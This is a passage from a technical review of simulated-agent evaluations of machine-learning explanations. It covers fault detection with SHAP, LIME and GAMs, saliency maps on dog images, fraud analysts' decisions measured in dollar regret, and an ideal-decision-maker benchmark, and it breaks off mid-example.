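Chen and colleagues turned the open-ended task into a yes/no question about whether the training data contained the fault. They also added LIME and a baseline that used only the model's predictions. As with other global questions, each observation was a set of data points with predictions and explanations from its own base model, whose training data had a 50% chance of containing the fault. The data points came from that model's training data, so a set drawn from faulty data could include people with false ages.

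The table shows the agents' accuracy for different set sizes when the fault affected 30% of high earners, and the accuracy of crowdworkers, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Explanation | 1 point | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | People (1,000 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 63.2% | 84.0% | 99.8% | 100% | 67.4% ± 11.5 |
| GAM | 64.8% | 87.7% | 100% | 100% | 64.4% ± 7.2 |
| LIME | 55.2% | 56.9% | 64.5% | 75.9% | 48.0% ± 5.4 |
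| Prediction only | 57.5% | 57.4% | 58.2% | 67.3% | 40.7% ± 5.2 |

The agent needs larger sets mostly because small ones may not include anyone aged 38. In the made-up data, a 30% fault gives 750 high earners a false age of 38, which brings the number listed as 38 to 1,000 of the 10,000 people (10%). A random set of ten has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of including at least one of them. An agent that recognised the fault whenever a set included one of them, and only then, and was always right about clean data, would score 83% with ten points, 55% with one and almost exactly 100% with 100. These figures are close to the SHAP results except for single points, where the real agent presumably also used smaller changes in other people's scores.

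Chen and colleagues concluded that a user study would have to show participants many explanations at once. Since 1,000 lists of scores are too many to read, they used scatter plots like the ones in Kaur and colleagues' study, with one plot per feature and one dot per data point. A spike of about 100 dots at a single age is easy to see. The simulation therefore helped them design the display as well as choose the explanations. They tested smaller sets only with the agents, so it is unknown how many dots people need.

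### Crowdworkers look for a "bug"

The 80 participants, 20 for each kind of information, were told they would look for a "bug" in AI systems that predict income. The instructions explained how to read a plot but did not describe the bug, so participants had to work out what it looked like from the feedback in the practice round.

SHAP and GAM were both significantly better than LIME (*p* = 0.041 and 0.036) and than the predictions alone (*p* = 0.001 for both). SHAP and GAM did not differ significantly from each other (*p* = 0.998), and neither did LIME and the predictions alone (*p* = 0.615). For the agents, too, SHAP and GAM were much more useful than LIME or the predictions alone.

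The 27-point gap between the SHAP group and the group that saw only the predictions exaggerates how much SHAP helped, because the predictions-only group did significantly worse than guessing, for no obvious reason. Compared with guessing, SHAP's advantage is 17 points. SHAP also seems to have helped only some participants. The standard deviation of scores in its group was 27 points. If seven people had answered every question correctly and thirteen had guessed, the average would be 67.5% and the standard deviation about 26 points. In the GAM group the standard deviation was only 16 points, so probably most people there did a little better than guessing and few mastered the task.

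An agent scored 76% with LIME, but people scored 48%, so the agent's score did not guarantee that LIME would help people. A researcher who selected explanations for a user study by requiring an agent score above, say, 70% would have included LIME.

### Why LIME and SHAP change places

LIME did far better than SHAP and the GAM on the effect of changing one feature, but worse than both on missing values. Chen and colleagues do not explain the difference, though an idealised calculation suggests a reason.

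Suppose the fault adds a spike of height *h* at age 38 to a model that sums one curve per feature. The GAM's curve for age has the same spike. SHAP subtracts the average, so if 10% of people are listed as 38, their SHAP score for age rises by 0.9*h*, while everyone else's falls by 0.1*h*. LIME instead fits a straight line to the model's predictions for altered copies of a person, which span many ages. For a 38-year-old, the spike leaves the slope unchanged if the copies' ages are spread evenly on both sides of 38. For a 30-year-old whose copies vary in age with a standard deviation of 10 years, the spike raises the slope by about 0.002*h* per year (ignoring the extra weight LIME gives to closer copies).

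The earlier question was about a slope, which LIME estimates. The missing-values error changes the height of a curve at one age, and SHAP and GAM scores measure height. So no single ranking of the three methods, by faithfulness or any other proxy metric, could have been right for both tasks.

### Ten or thirty per cent

Kaur and colleagues describe a fault that affects 10% of high earners. When Chen and colleagues recreated it, their plots for age did not look much like the published ones. The resemblance was much closer when the fault affected 30% of high earners, though they judged this by eye. The original description could also mean 10% of everyone in the data, all of them high earners. If a quarter of people are high earners, that would be 40% of high earners. It is therefore uncertain how strong a fault the eleven data scientists were looking for.

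The strength of the fault matters for the agents. These are their results with 1,000 data points per set:

| Explanation | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 81.3% | 82.3% | 100% | 100% |
| GAM | 58.7% | 75.2% | 100% | 100% |
| LIME | 60.9% | 61.8% | 60.2% | 68.7% |
| Prediction only | 54.4% | 56.1% | 56.6% | 65.0% |

At 10%, the results for SHAP and GAM varied by ±28.0 and ±21.6 points over the three splits of the data. Chen and colleagues call these figures standard errors, but SHAP's three accuracies average 82.3%, which limits their standard error to about 18 points, so 28.0 is probably the standard deviation. A standard deviation that large would be consistent with two agents that were nearly perfect and one that was guessing. In that case, none of the three would be close to the average, and the likely problem would be unreliable training rather than a lack of information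 in SHAP. A researcher who sees this much variation should train more agents and look at their scores individually.

LIME's score of 68.7% at 30% is also seven points lower than in the earlier table, apparently for the same settings, so a difference of that size is weak evidence.

At 5%, SHAP does far better than the GAM. But the two had different base models, which may have learned the weaker fault to different degrees. Kaur and colleagues faced the same problem, although their two models were about equally accurate (0.907 and 0.904).

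### Redundant features

Chen and colleagues tested redundant features only with agents. In the version without the fault, they replaced one of the two education features with random values, so only the other was informative. They varied the strength of the fault by changing the share of people for whom the two features matched.

| Explanation | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
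| SHAP | 74.7% | 78.3% | 87.5% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| GAM | 56.5% | 58.9% | 84.0% | 69.8% | 71.9% |
| LIME | 56.7% | 57.3% | 54.5% | 54.8% | 55.3% |
| Prediction only | 57.6% | 56.6% | 53.7% | 55.2% | 58.8% |

SHAP improves steadily as the fault gets stronger, but the GAM does not. The GAM's results vary by about 25 points at the three highest strengths, so the agent may again have learned the task on only some splits. It is unknown whether SHAP would help people. The only human evidence is that three of Kaur and colleagues' eleven participants raised the problem, and they did not have to tell redundant features from random ones.

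The random feature may have made the task easier for reasons that have little to do with redundancy. Random values don't help a model predict, so an agent could answer that the fault is absent if it finds an education feature with scores near zero. In practice, a data scientist would be more likely to compare two redundant features with one informative feature on its own, which would not provide this clue.

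### What the agents missed

Both faults can be detected from the data without a model explanation. In the made-up example, a set of 1,000 people contains about 25 aged 38 if the data are clean and about 100 if the missing-values fault affects 30% of high earners, so counting them would give the right answer almost every time. Redundant features are just as easy to detect by checking whether the two education columns match. If the baseline agents received the data points along with the predictions, as Chen and colleagues' procedure specifies, they had enough information to detect both faults. However, they scored 67% on missing values and under 60% on redundant features.

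The agents were small networks trained on at most 1,000 observations, and such a network has difficulty picking out one exact age from a rescaled number. SHAP turns the same pattern into an unusually high score, which is much easier to learn. This is a real benefit, and people may get it from the plots too. But a histogram of ages would reveal the fault to a data scientist, so the low baseline does not mean that people need an explanation to find it. Chen and colleagues note that there may be other ways to find these faults.

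The agent's architecture also affects the results. When Chen and colleagues joined the representations of the data points end to end, instead of adding them up as in the standard agent, accuracy with SHAP and 100 points per set fell from 99.8% to 57.9%, about the same as the standard agent's accuracy without an explanation. Reaching 99.5% took 4.5 times as much training data. LightGBM agents also had low accuracy, though Chen and colleagues give no figures. Adding a layer to the standard agent made little difference. With a poor choice of agent, the screening would have rejected SHAP, which later did best with people.

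### Wrong labels on pictures of dogs

Chen and colleagues also tried a SimEval on images, based on a study in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020). In that study, 54 participants played quality testers for a company that sells animal classification models. They saw pictures of dogs with a model's predicted breeds and saliency maps from one of three methods, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. Median ratings for a sound model were 3 or 4, depending on the method. For a model trained on wrong labels they were 1 or 2, but participants overwhelmingly based these ratings on the predicted breeds rather than the maps.

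The maps probably gave little help in detecting wrong labels. In a separate experiment with birds and dogs, Adebayo and colleagues gave 10% of the training images the wrong label. They then compared an image's map from a model trained on its correct label with its map from a model trained on the wrong label. For every method they tested, the similarity between the two maps was between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical.

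In Chen and colleagues' simulation, an agent given the images and the predicted breeds detected label errors with over 95% accuracy. Agents given the images and saliency maps scored between 50% and 65%, even after changes to their architecture. This agrees with the human study, but it does not show whether maps add anything to predictions, because no agent received both. Adding maps could hardly have improved on the accuracy achieved with predictions alone. Anyone who can recognise the breed can see that the prediction is wrong. Adebayo and colleagues raise the same concern about their participants, who might have relied more on the maps if they had known nothing about the subject.

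Saliency maps were more helpful when the fault was a spurious correlation, where the model learns to use something irrelevant, such as the background, that happens to accompany a class in the training data. This was the only fault for which participants did not rely mainly on the model's predictions. Most noticed that the maps highlighted unexpected parts of the image, although some still recommended the model. Chen and colleagues could not recreate this fault because the code was not available.

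### Faults that nobody has described

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) found that explanations did not reliably reveal a spurious signal if the user did not already know what to look for, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also sometimes pointed to a spurious signal that the model did not use.

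In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) responded with a test much like a SimEval. They added a small square, a stripe or random noise to one class in two collections of computer-generated shapes. For each signal, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. A classifier stood in for the user and predicted from a single explanation which kind of model had produced it. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each.

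| Explanation | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training examples | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the explanations contained information about the fault, and far more than one would expect from the dog experiment. But on 3dshapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even for images that neither contained the spurious signal nor belonged to the affected class. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in these maps that a person could use. They ran no user study, but probably no one could match the classifier on these images. The two groups of models were trained on different data, and the classifier may have detected subtle side effects of this difference.

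The classifier also had an advantage that a user looking for an unknown fault would not have, because it trained on many labelled explanations from models with exactly that fault. These results therefore don't rule out the possibility that explanations fail when users don't know what to look for. Chen and colleagues' agents had the same advantage, as did their crowdworkers after the practice round, but Kaur and colleagues' participants had no such examples. To simulate their situation more closely, a researcher could train the agent on several kinds of fault and test it on one it has never encountered.

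## Supporting fraud analysts' decisions

A fraud analyst at an online merchant has to decide whether a transaction is fraudulent. This question is about the customer, whereas the questions in the earlier use cases were about the base model or its training data. The base model's score already estimates the answer, and an explanation might help the analyst judge when to trust the score.

Two studies tested this with the same three professional analysts. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) then simulated the second study, so SimEvals can be compared with experts doing their own job.

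### The analysts' task

The second study, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024), used real transactions from a large merchant. (An early version came out in 2022, before the simulation.) The merchant's fraud model, a random forest, scores each transaction from 0 to 1,000. The system approves transactions below 500 and declines those above 617, and analysts review most of the rest. The cases they review are the ones the model is least certain about, and about 15% of them are fraudulent. An analyst can approve a transaction, decline it, or escalate it to a senior colleague.

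Each transaction has 112 features, such as addresses and the card's history. The study compared LIME with TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, two methods designed for models made of decision trees. TreeSHAP computes SHAP scores, and TreeInterpreter follows a transaction down each tree and credits each change in the prediction to the feature that caused it. Analysts saw only the six features with the largest scores, in red if they pointed towards fraud and in green if they pointed away from it.

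The experiment had seven conditions, with 500 transactions each. In one, analysts saw only the transaction. In another they also saw the model's score, and in three more they saw the score and an explanation. The last two conditions were placebos, in which the "explanation" listed random features or irrelevant details such as the seconds in the time of purchase. Because there were only three analysts, Amarasinghe and colleagues randomly assigned transactions, rather than people, to conditions, so no two conditions shared a transaction.

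### Counting mistakes in dollars

Accuracy is a poor measure of this work. Approving everything would be right 85% of the time, and approving a fraudulent transaction costs the merchant more than blocking a legitimate one of the same value. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions:

regret = 1 − (realised revenue / possible revenue)

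If *v* is the value of a transaction, the calculation works as follows:

- Approving a legitimate transaction earns (1 + *λ*)*v*. The customer's future business is worth *λ* = 3 times the current purchase, so the total is 4*v*.
- Blocking a legitimate transaction loses (*β* + *δλ*)*v*. The merchant loses the sale with probability *β* = 0.5 and the future business with probability *δ* = 0.1, which makes the expected loss 0.8*v*.
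- Approving a fraudulent transaction loses 3*v*, which covers the refund, the goods and longer-term risks such as attracting more fraud.
- Blocking a fraudulent transaction earns and loses nothing.

(The paper sets the parameter for approved fraud, *α*, to −3 but adds it to the losses in its expanded formula. The loss has to be +3 for that formula to agree with the definition.)

Suppose an analyst reviews 20 transactions worth $100 each, of which 17 are legitimate. The possible revenue is 17 × $400 = $6,800. If her only mistake is approving one fraudulent transaction, she loses $300, and her regret is 4.4%. A colleague who instead blocks three legitimate transactions loses $240, for a regret of 3.5%. His mistakes cost the merchant less, although his accuracy is 85% and hers is 95%.

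For reference, if fraudulent and legitimate transactions have the same average value, the same parameters give a regret of about 13% for approving everything and 20% for blocking everything.

### Slower decisions, no less regret

| What analysts saw | Regret | Accuracy | Escalated | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 s |
| Transaction and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 2.2% | 51.3 s |
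| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 3.2% | 67.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 2.8% | 65.6 s |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 2.6% | 57.7 s |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 s |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 1.6% | 62.2 s |

No explanation significantly changed regret compared with the score alone, and the placebos did about as well as the real explanations. LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret.

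The score made analysts 28 seconds faster on average, mostly because they escalated less. The mean time adds a 600-second penalty for each escalation, so a drop of 3.7 percentage points in escalations accounts for 22 of the 28 seconds. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter then slowed analysts down by about 16 and 14 seconds. Part of this slowdown could be due to order, since TreeSHAP was the first explanation they saw and the placebos were the last. Despite the slowdown, analysts said they were sure of their decision over 10 percentage points more often with explanations than with the score alone.

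The first study, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), tested the same three methods under less realistic conditions. Half of the transactions were fraudulent, analysts could not escalate, and the main measure of correctness was accuracy. Accuracy was 62% when analysts saw only the transaction, 51% when they also saw the score, and between 57% and 60% with an explanation. The score therefore seemed to reduce accuracy in the first study but improve it in the second. The mix of transactions probably matters, because analysts approve most of what they see, and approving is correct 85% of the time at the real rate of fraud but only half the time in a balanced sample.

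Jesus and colleagues reported that explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the score alone, and the study by Amarasinghe and colleagues agrees on that comparison. Yet Amarasinghe and colleagues describe their conclusion about explanations as drastically different, and say the first study attributed a significant gain in accuracy to them.

### Random forests in the analysts' place

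Martin and colleagues trained one agent for each of the three explanation methods and one baseline agent without explanations. Every agent received the transaction and the model's score. The use case label was whether the transaction was fraudulent. Each explanation was a list of 112 numbers, all zero except for the scores of the six features shown to the analysts.

The agents were random forests, which had done better than single decision trees in a search over 12 settings. Each trained on 1,000 transactions and was scored on 500 others, chosen to match those the analysts had reviewed in the same arm. The search also used validation performance, so the agents' results may be slightly too good. The table gives regret with 90% confidence intervals.

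| Arm | Fraud model alone | Agent | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeInterpreter | 10.2% (7.5–12.1) | 7.1% (5.4–8.7) | 10.0% (8.1–11.9) |
| TreeSHAP | 10.9% (7.8–14.2) | 8.1% (5.2–10.5) | 9.7% (7.8–11.6) |
| LIME | 16.4% (9.9–22.6) | 10.3% (6.1–13.1) | 11.6% (8.7–14.5) |
| Score, no explanation | 13.3% (8.2–17.2) | 9.7% (4.7–12.7) | 9.2% (6.8–11.2) |

None of the explanations gave the agents or the analysts a detectable advantage over the baseline. Martin and colleagues take this as initial evidence for running SimEvals before user studies. They argue that a simulation could have led the original team to choose better explanations.

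### Parroting

An agent that receives the fraud model's score can ignore everything else and call every transaction above some cut-off fraudulent, a shortcut Martin and colleagues call parroting. Parroting agents would do equally well whatever explanation they received, so a null result would not show whether the explanations were useful. Poché and colleagues suspected language models of taking a similar shortcut.

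Martin and colleagues compared each agent with the fraud model alone to rule out the possibility that the agents relied only on the model's score. Every agent that had explanations had lower regret than the model, so they concluded that these agents could not have relied on the score alone.

This check doesn't show that any agent used an explanation. The baseline agent had no explanations, yet its regret was 3.6 points lower than the fraud model's, compared with 3.1 points lower with TreeInterpreter and 2.8 with TreeSHAP. All the agents received the transactions and could have made these gains by learning from them.

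It doesn't fully rule out parroting either, because an agent can improve on the fraud model just by moving the cut-off. If *p* is the probability of fraud, the expected loss is 3*pv* for approving a transaction and 0.8(1 − *p*)*v* for declining it. These are equal when *p* is about 21%. If the fraud model's decisions used a cut-off of 50%, for example, an agent could reduce regret by lowering it towards 21%, using only the score.

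A better control would be an agent trained on the score alone. If the other agents beat it, they must be using the transaction or the explanation. Giving an agent explanations from other transactions would then help separate the effects of the two.

### What agreement on a null result is worth

The simulation and the test with analysts both found no effect, but they would also have agreed if neither could detect one. The intervals in the table suggest that an explanation would have had to reduce the baseline agent's regret by four or five points, out of 9.7, for the simulation to detect it. The test with analysts would have needed a reduction of about three points, out of 9.2. Both tests would probably have missed an explanation that prevented a fifth of the losses, even though it would be valuable to a merchant.

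Regret is a noisy measure because it depends on dollar values. One approved fraud of $5,000 counts as much as fifty of $100, and each arm contained only about 75 fraudulent transactions.

The arms are also hard to compare because each has different transactions. The fraud model's decisions don't depend on the explanations, yet its regret ranges from 10.2% to 16.4% across arms. This 6.2-point spread is about twice the agents' (3.2) and more than twice the analysts' (2.4). Martin and colleagues point out that both agents and analysts had lower regret with TreeInterpreter and TreeSHAP than with LIME, though not significantly. The fraud model's regret was also lower in those two arms, so the LIME arm may have had harder or more expensive transactions.

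The four agents rank in the same order as the fraud model's performance on each agent's transactions. After adjusting for this, the LIME agent reduced regret by 37% relative to the fraud model, the TreeInterpreter agent by 30%, the baseline agent by 27% and the TreeSHAP agent by 26%. The LIME agent moved from last place to first, but the intervals are too wide for either rank to mean much.

A simulation could score every agent on the same transactions, because agents, unlike analysts, can review a transaction several times without remembering it. This would remove the noise that comes from scoring agents on different transactions. Martin and colleagues did not do this because they wanted to match the user study.

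There is also reason to expect a null result here whether or not explanations help people, because the agents already had the transaction from which the explanation is computed. In theory, an ideal decision-maker would gain nothing from the explanation. A person might still benefit if it directed her attention to the right six of 112 features, but an agent that can process all 112 has less need for that. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* varied how much information a simulated user could handle and found that the value of short explanations depended on this limit. A fraud agent with a similar limit would be a fairer test of a six-feature explanation.

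The agreement would be more convincing if the simulation had also identified an explanation that did help analysts. Without such a case, it is unclear whether the method can distinguish good explanations from bad ones on this task. The agents' scores also don't include time, so the method could not have predicted that explanations would slow analysts down, which was the clearest harm in the field study.

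### Different decisions on the same transactions

Similar totals can come from different decisions, so Martin and colleagues tested how well an agent's output predicted whether the analyst would call a transaction fraudulent. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the agent's output is higher for a randomly chosen transaction the analyst called fraudulent than for a randomly chosen one she didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

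| Arm | Fraud model's score | Agent's output |
|---|---|---|
| TreeInterpreter | 0.734 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.695 | 0.675 |
| TreeSHAP | 0.703 | 0.731 |

The agents predicted the analysts' decisions moderately well, but no better than the fraud model's score did. The analysts saw that score, so their reliance on it may explain some of the association.

Counts in the paper's appendix show the disagreement more directly. Combining the three explanation arms and leaving out escalated cases gives 1,455 transactions:

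| | Analyst approved | Analyst declined |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent: legitimate** | 1,103 (8% fraudulent) | 119 (11% fraudulent) |
| **Agent: fraudulent** | 145 (37% fraudulent) | 88 (66% fraudulent) |

Agents and analysts agreed on 82% of the transactions, but chance alone would produce about 74% agreement because both considered most transactions legitimate. Of the 207 transactions that analysts declined, the agents identified only 88 as fraudulent.

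When the agents and analysts disagreed, the agents' decisions were usually better for the merchant. Of the transactions that only the agent considered fraudulent, 37% were fraudulent, above the 21% threshold at which declining becomes worthwhile for the merchant. Of those that only the analyst declined, 11% were fraudulent. This comparison again assumes that fraudulent and legitimate transactions have similar values. The analysts' screens therefore contained useful information that the analysts did not act on. However, the agents had the advantage of 1,000 labelled examples, while the analysts received no feedback during the experiment, which they later described as an important difference from their normal work.

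Martin and colleagues say that SimEvals don't aim to reproduce how people decide, so the weak match does not contradict the method. But because the match is weak, the similar totals are not evidence of similar reasoning.

### Hiding the transaction

A simulation can also test a study design that nobody has tried yet. Martin and colleagues removed the transaction from the agents' input, leaving only the score and the explanation. If an agent does nearly as well without the transaction details, analysts might save time by working from a much shorter screen.

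| Explanation | Regret with transaction | Regret without transaction |
|---|---|---|
| TreeInterpreter | 7.1% (5.4–8.7) | 7.2% (4.9–8.9) |
| TreeSHAP | 8.1% (5.2–10.5) | 9.7% (7.6–12.0) |
| LIME | 10.3% (6.1–13.1) | 15.2% (12.4–19.7) |

Each row compares two agents on the same transactions, so the differences within a row are more reliable than those between explanation methods. TreeInterpreter's loss was close to zero. Martin and colleagues also describe TreeSHAP's loss as small, although regret rose by a fifth. LIME's loss was statistically significant.

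LIME probably did worse because its explanations varied so little. Across the transactions shown to analysts, only 31 of the 112 features ever appeared in LIME's top six, compared with 89 for TreeSHAP and 104 for TreeInterpreter. In the first fraud study, one feature appeared in 90% of LIME's explanations.

This variant also provides some indirect evidence on parroting. Without the transaction, the LIME agent did only slightly better than the fraud model (15.2% against 16.4%), as expected if it had little to use besides the score. The TreeInterpreter agent beat the fraud model in its own arm by a wider margin (7.2% against 10.2%), so it may well have used the explanations. But the intervals overlap, and confirming this would still require testing an agent that sees only the score.

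Martin and colleagues interviewed the three analysts from the field study to find out whether analysts could work this way. Each analyst filled in a spreadsheet with a row for every feature and a column for every reason to consider a transaction fraudulent or legitimate, such as a suspicious address, rating each feature's importance for each reason from 0 to 4. The researchers then averaged the ratings of the six features in an explanation to measure how well it matched what analysts look for.

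| Explanation | Reasons for fraud | Reasons for legitimacy |
|---|---|---|
| TreeInterpreter | 2.21 (2.09–2.37) | 1.28 (1.26–1.29) |
| TreeSHAP | 2.15 (2.02–2.32) | 1.22 (1.20–1.23) |
| LIME | 2.05 (1.95–2.15) | 1.22 (1.21–1.23) |

For fraud, the order is the same as in the simulation, but the differences are at most 0.16 on a four-point scale and the intervals overlap. Ratings for six random features would have shown whether a score of about 2 is high.

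The low ratings for legitimate transactions are a more serious problem for the design. Analysts explained that they consider all features about equally important when a transaction is legitimate. This makes sense because approving a transaction means finding nothing wrong, whereas one suspicious detail can be enough to decline it. About 85% of the transactions they review are legitimate, so a screen showing six features would be least suitable for the most common case.

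Hiding the transaction also hides anything the analyst might notice that the fraud model misses, and catching such things is one reason to have a person review uncertain cases. The agents had no knowledge from outside the data, so the simulation could not measure this loss. A less drastic option would be to keep the transaction available but use the explanation to decide what to display first. After the field study, the analysts asked for something similar, explanations that would change the interface to direct them to relevant information. Martin and colleagues call their evidence mixed and say the design would need a user study.

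### A later test with healthcare professionals

Comparisons between simulations and practitioners are still rare. In a recent one, *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) used language models to repeat five earlier studies of explanations. In one of those earlier studies, 70 healthcare professionals tried to improve a random forest by changing its training data, using a dashboard that described the data, the model (through SHAP scores and decision rules) or both. The combined dashboard led to significantly better accuracy than either of the others.

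Kenny and colleagues gave the same task to 14 language models, with 100 runs per dashboard and five attempts in each run. They compared each language model's ranking of the dashboards with the professionals' ranking. The rank correlation was positive for 12 of the 14, and six reproduced the order exactly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because three dashboards can be ranked in only six ways, three of which correlate positively with the professionals' ranking, and language models given the same prompts are likely to make similar mistakes. Only five of the 14 had a 95% interval entirely above zero, and even those intervals don't account for uncertainty in the professionals' ranking, which was based partly on small differences.

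The two language models with negative correlations, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus, were among the better performers on several of the other studies. A model's success at simulating one group of participants was therefore a poor guide to how well it would simulate these professionals.

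## What an agent's accuracy measures

An agent's accuracy depends on both the information it receives and how well it uses that information. To separate the two, it helps to know how well an ideal decision-maker would do by making the best possible use of all the information shown. Guo and colleagues take this ideal decision-maker from decision theory and use it to calculate how much an explanation could contribute to a task.

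### An ideal decision-maker as a yardstick

In this framework, the state *s* is the fact the decision-maker doesn't know, and the action *a* is what she chooses to do. The utility *u*(*a*, *s*) is her payoff, and the signal *v* is everything she sees before choosing. The ideal decision-maker, or rational agent, also knows how often each state occurs with each signal. It calculates the probability of each state given the signal and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Its average payoff is the rational agent benchmark:

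*R*(*V*) = E[ max over *a* of E[ *u*(*a*, *s*) | *v* ] ]

In Guo and colleagues' main example, a physician decides whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and not performing one is worth 0.5 either way. A biopsy is therefore worthwhile when the disease is more than 50% likely. Suppose that 38% of patients have it. Without information about individual patients, the best policy is never to perform a biopsy, which has an expected value of 0.5, the baseline *R*(∅). Suppose also that X-rays flag 40% of the patients, and that 80% of those flagged have the disease. Performing a biopsy only on them has an expected value of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62, so the X-rays are worth 0.12.

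Guo and colleagues estimated the same value, 0.12 or roughly a quarter of the baseline, from hospital records with chest X-rays. They first had to group similar X-rays, because every X-ray is unique and an ideal decision-maker that knew the outcome for each one would never be wrong. Grouping prevents this but discards detail. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a physician who sees the original X-ray could therefore, in principle, beat the benchmark.

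They define three values, where *X* is the data about the case and *A* is what people decide without the explanation:

| Value of an explanation | Definition | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | *R*(*X*) − *R*(∅) | The most anyone could gain from the data about each case |
| Human-complementary | *R*(*X*) − *R*(*A*) | The part of that gain missing from people's own decisions |
| Behavioural | People's average payoff with the explanation minus their payoff without it | The actual effect on people |

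The theoretic value shows whether a task leaves any room for an explanation to help, but it is the same for every explanation. To compare explanations, Guo and colleagues also calculate what the ideal decision-maker would gain from seeing only the explanation, *R*(*Z*) − *R*(∅). For the X-rays, this value was higher for similar past cases than for LIME or SHAP, but far below 0.12 for all three.

*R*(*A*) is the payoff of an ideal decision-maker that sees people's decisions in place of the data. It can correct consistent mistakes, so physicians who were always wrong would be as useful to it as physicians who were always right. In the biopsy example, the human-complementary value was also about 0.12, so the decisions were worth almost nothing. No physician made these decisions, so the example illustrates the calculation but is not evidence about physicians. Guo and colleagues generated the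 decisions by applying a rule to findings in radiology reports, and used blood tests to determine who had heart disease.

### Random heatmaps that helped

For evidence on people, Guo and colleagues reanalysed earlier experiments. In one of these, Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked crowdworkers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The base model was right 87% of the time, while people without help do little better than chance. The reanalysis gives the following gains over seeing the model's prediction alone:

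| Explanation | Gain in accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Heatmap of the ten words with the largest weights | 10 points (7 to 13) |
| Two similar reviews | 8 points (4 to 11) |
| Heatmap of ten random words | 7 points (3 to 10) |

The random heatmap achieved most of the gain of the real one, although its highlighting had nothing to do with how the model made its prediction. The heatmaps probably made people more willing to follow a prediction that was usually right. Lai and Tan's other results support this explanation. Showing the prediction raised accuracy by about 21% relative to no help, and showing it with a statement that the model was highly accurate raised it by about 46%. Adding explanations instead of the statement had a similar effect.

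In the second experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive or negative. Four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues calculate that, with one exception, the explanations contained almost no information that people's own decisions lacked. They argue that a pilot study without explanations would have predicted the null result. This is plausible, but they made the calculation after the result was known.

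They also applied the framework to mechanistic interpretability, which explains models through their internal activity. They trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones, then randomly assigned each test prompt to one of the two. The task was to identify which model had produced the response. The explanations described the one to five most important features from a sparse autoencoder, and another language model, Qwen3-14B, did the task in place of the participant.

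For the ideal decision-maker, three features contained nearly all the useful information. Qwen's accuracy did not improve with one or two features, and it rose by 2 points with three features, 3 points with four and 4 points with five. Guo and colleagues conclude that Qwen failed to extract much of the available information, and suggest training as a remedy. The comparison is rather harsh on Qwen, because the ideal decision-maker knows how often each feature occurs with each model, whereas Qwen received no labelled examples. Because there are only two models, the benchmark also counts any difference between them as useful, even one unrelated to toxicity.

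### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation cannot improve the ideal decision-maker's performance if it already has the input and the prediction. The proof relies on three premises:

1. The explanation *z* is a function of the input *x* and the prediction *ŷ*.
2. The decision-maker sees all of *x* and *ŷ*.
3. It knows the joint distribution of signals and states, and can calculate the best action without cost or error.

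From the first two premises, the decision-maker could produce the explanation itself. In terms of probabilities,

*p*(*x*, *ŷ*, *z* | *s*) = *p*(*z* | *x*, *ŷ*) · *p*(*x*, *ŷ* | *s*)

The first factor on the right does not involve *s*, so once *x* and *ŷ* are known, the explanation gives no further evidence about the state. Anyone who has all three can ignore *z*.

The last step is a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If one can produce a second signal from a first without knowing the state, then an ideal decision-maker does at least as well with the first signal, whatever the utility function. Here each signal can be produced from the other, so neither can be better:

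*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*)

The prediction is redundant too if *x* includes everything the base model used, since the prediction is itself a function of *x*.

(LIME chooses its altered copies at random, so its weights are not strictly a function of the case. The result still holds, because the random choices are independent of the state.)

The third premise is much stronger than it looks. Suppose the loan officer has to say whether an applicant would get the loan without his debt. An ideal decision-maker with the applicant's income, debt and years in the job would already know the right answer for every combination of these numbers, even if it didn't know the lender's formula. Explanations are meant for people who lack this knowledge.

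### Exclusive-or

A small example shows how a redundant explanation can still help. The input is two bits, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and all four combinations are equally common. The base model computes exclusive-or, so it outputs 1 if exactly one bit is 1. The agent has to predict this output with a linear rule, answering 1 when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is above zero.

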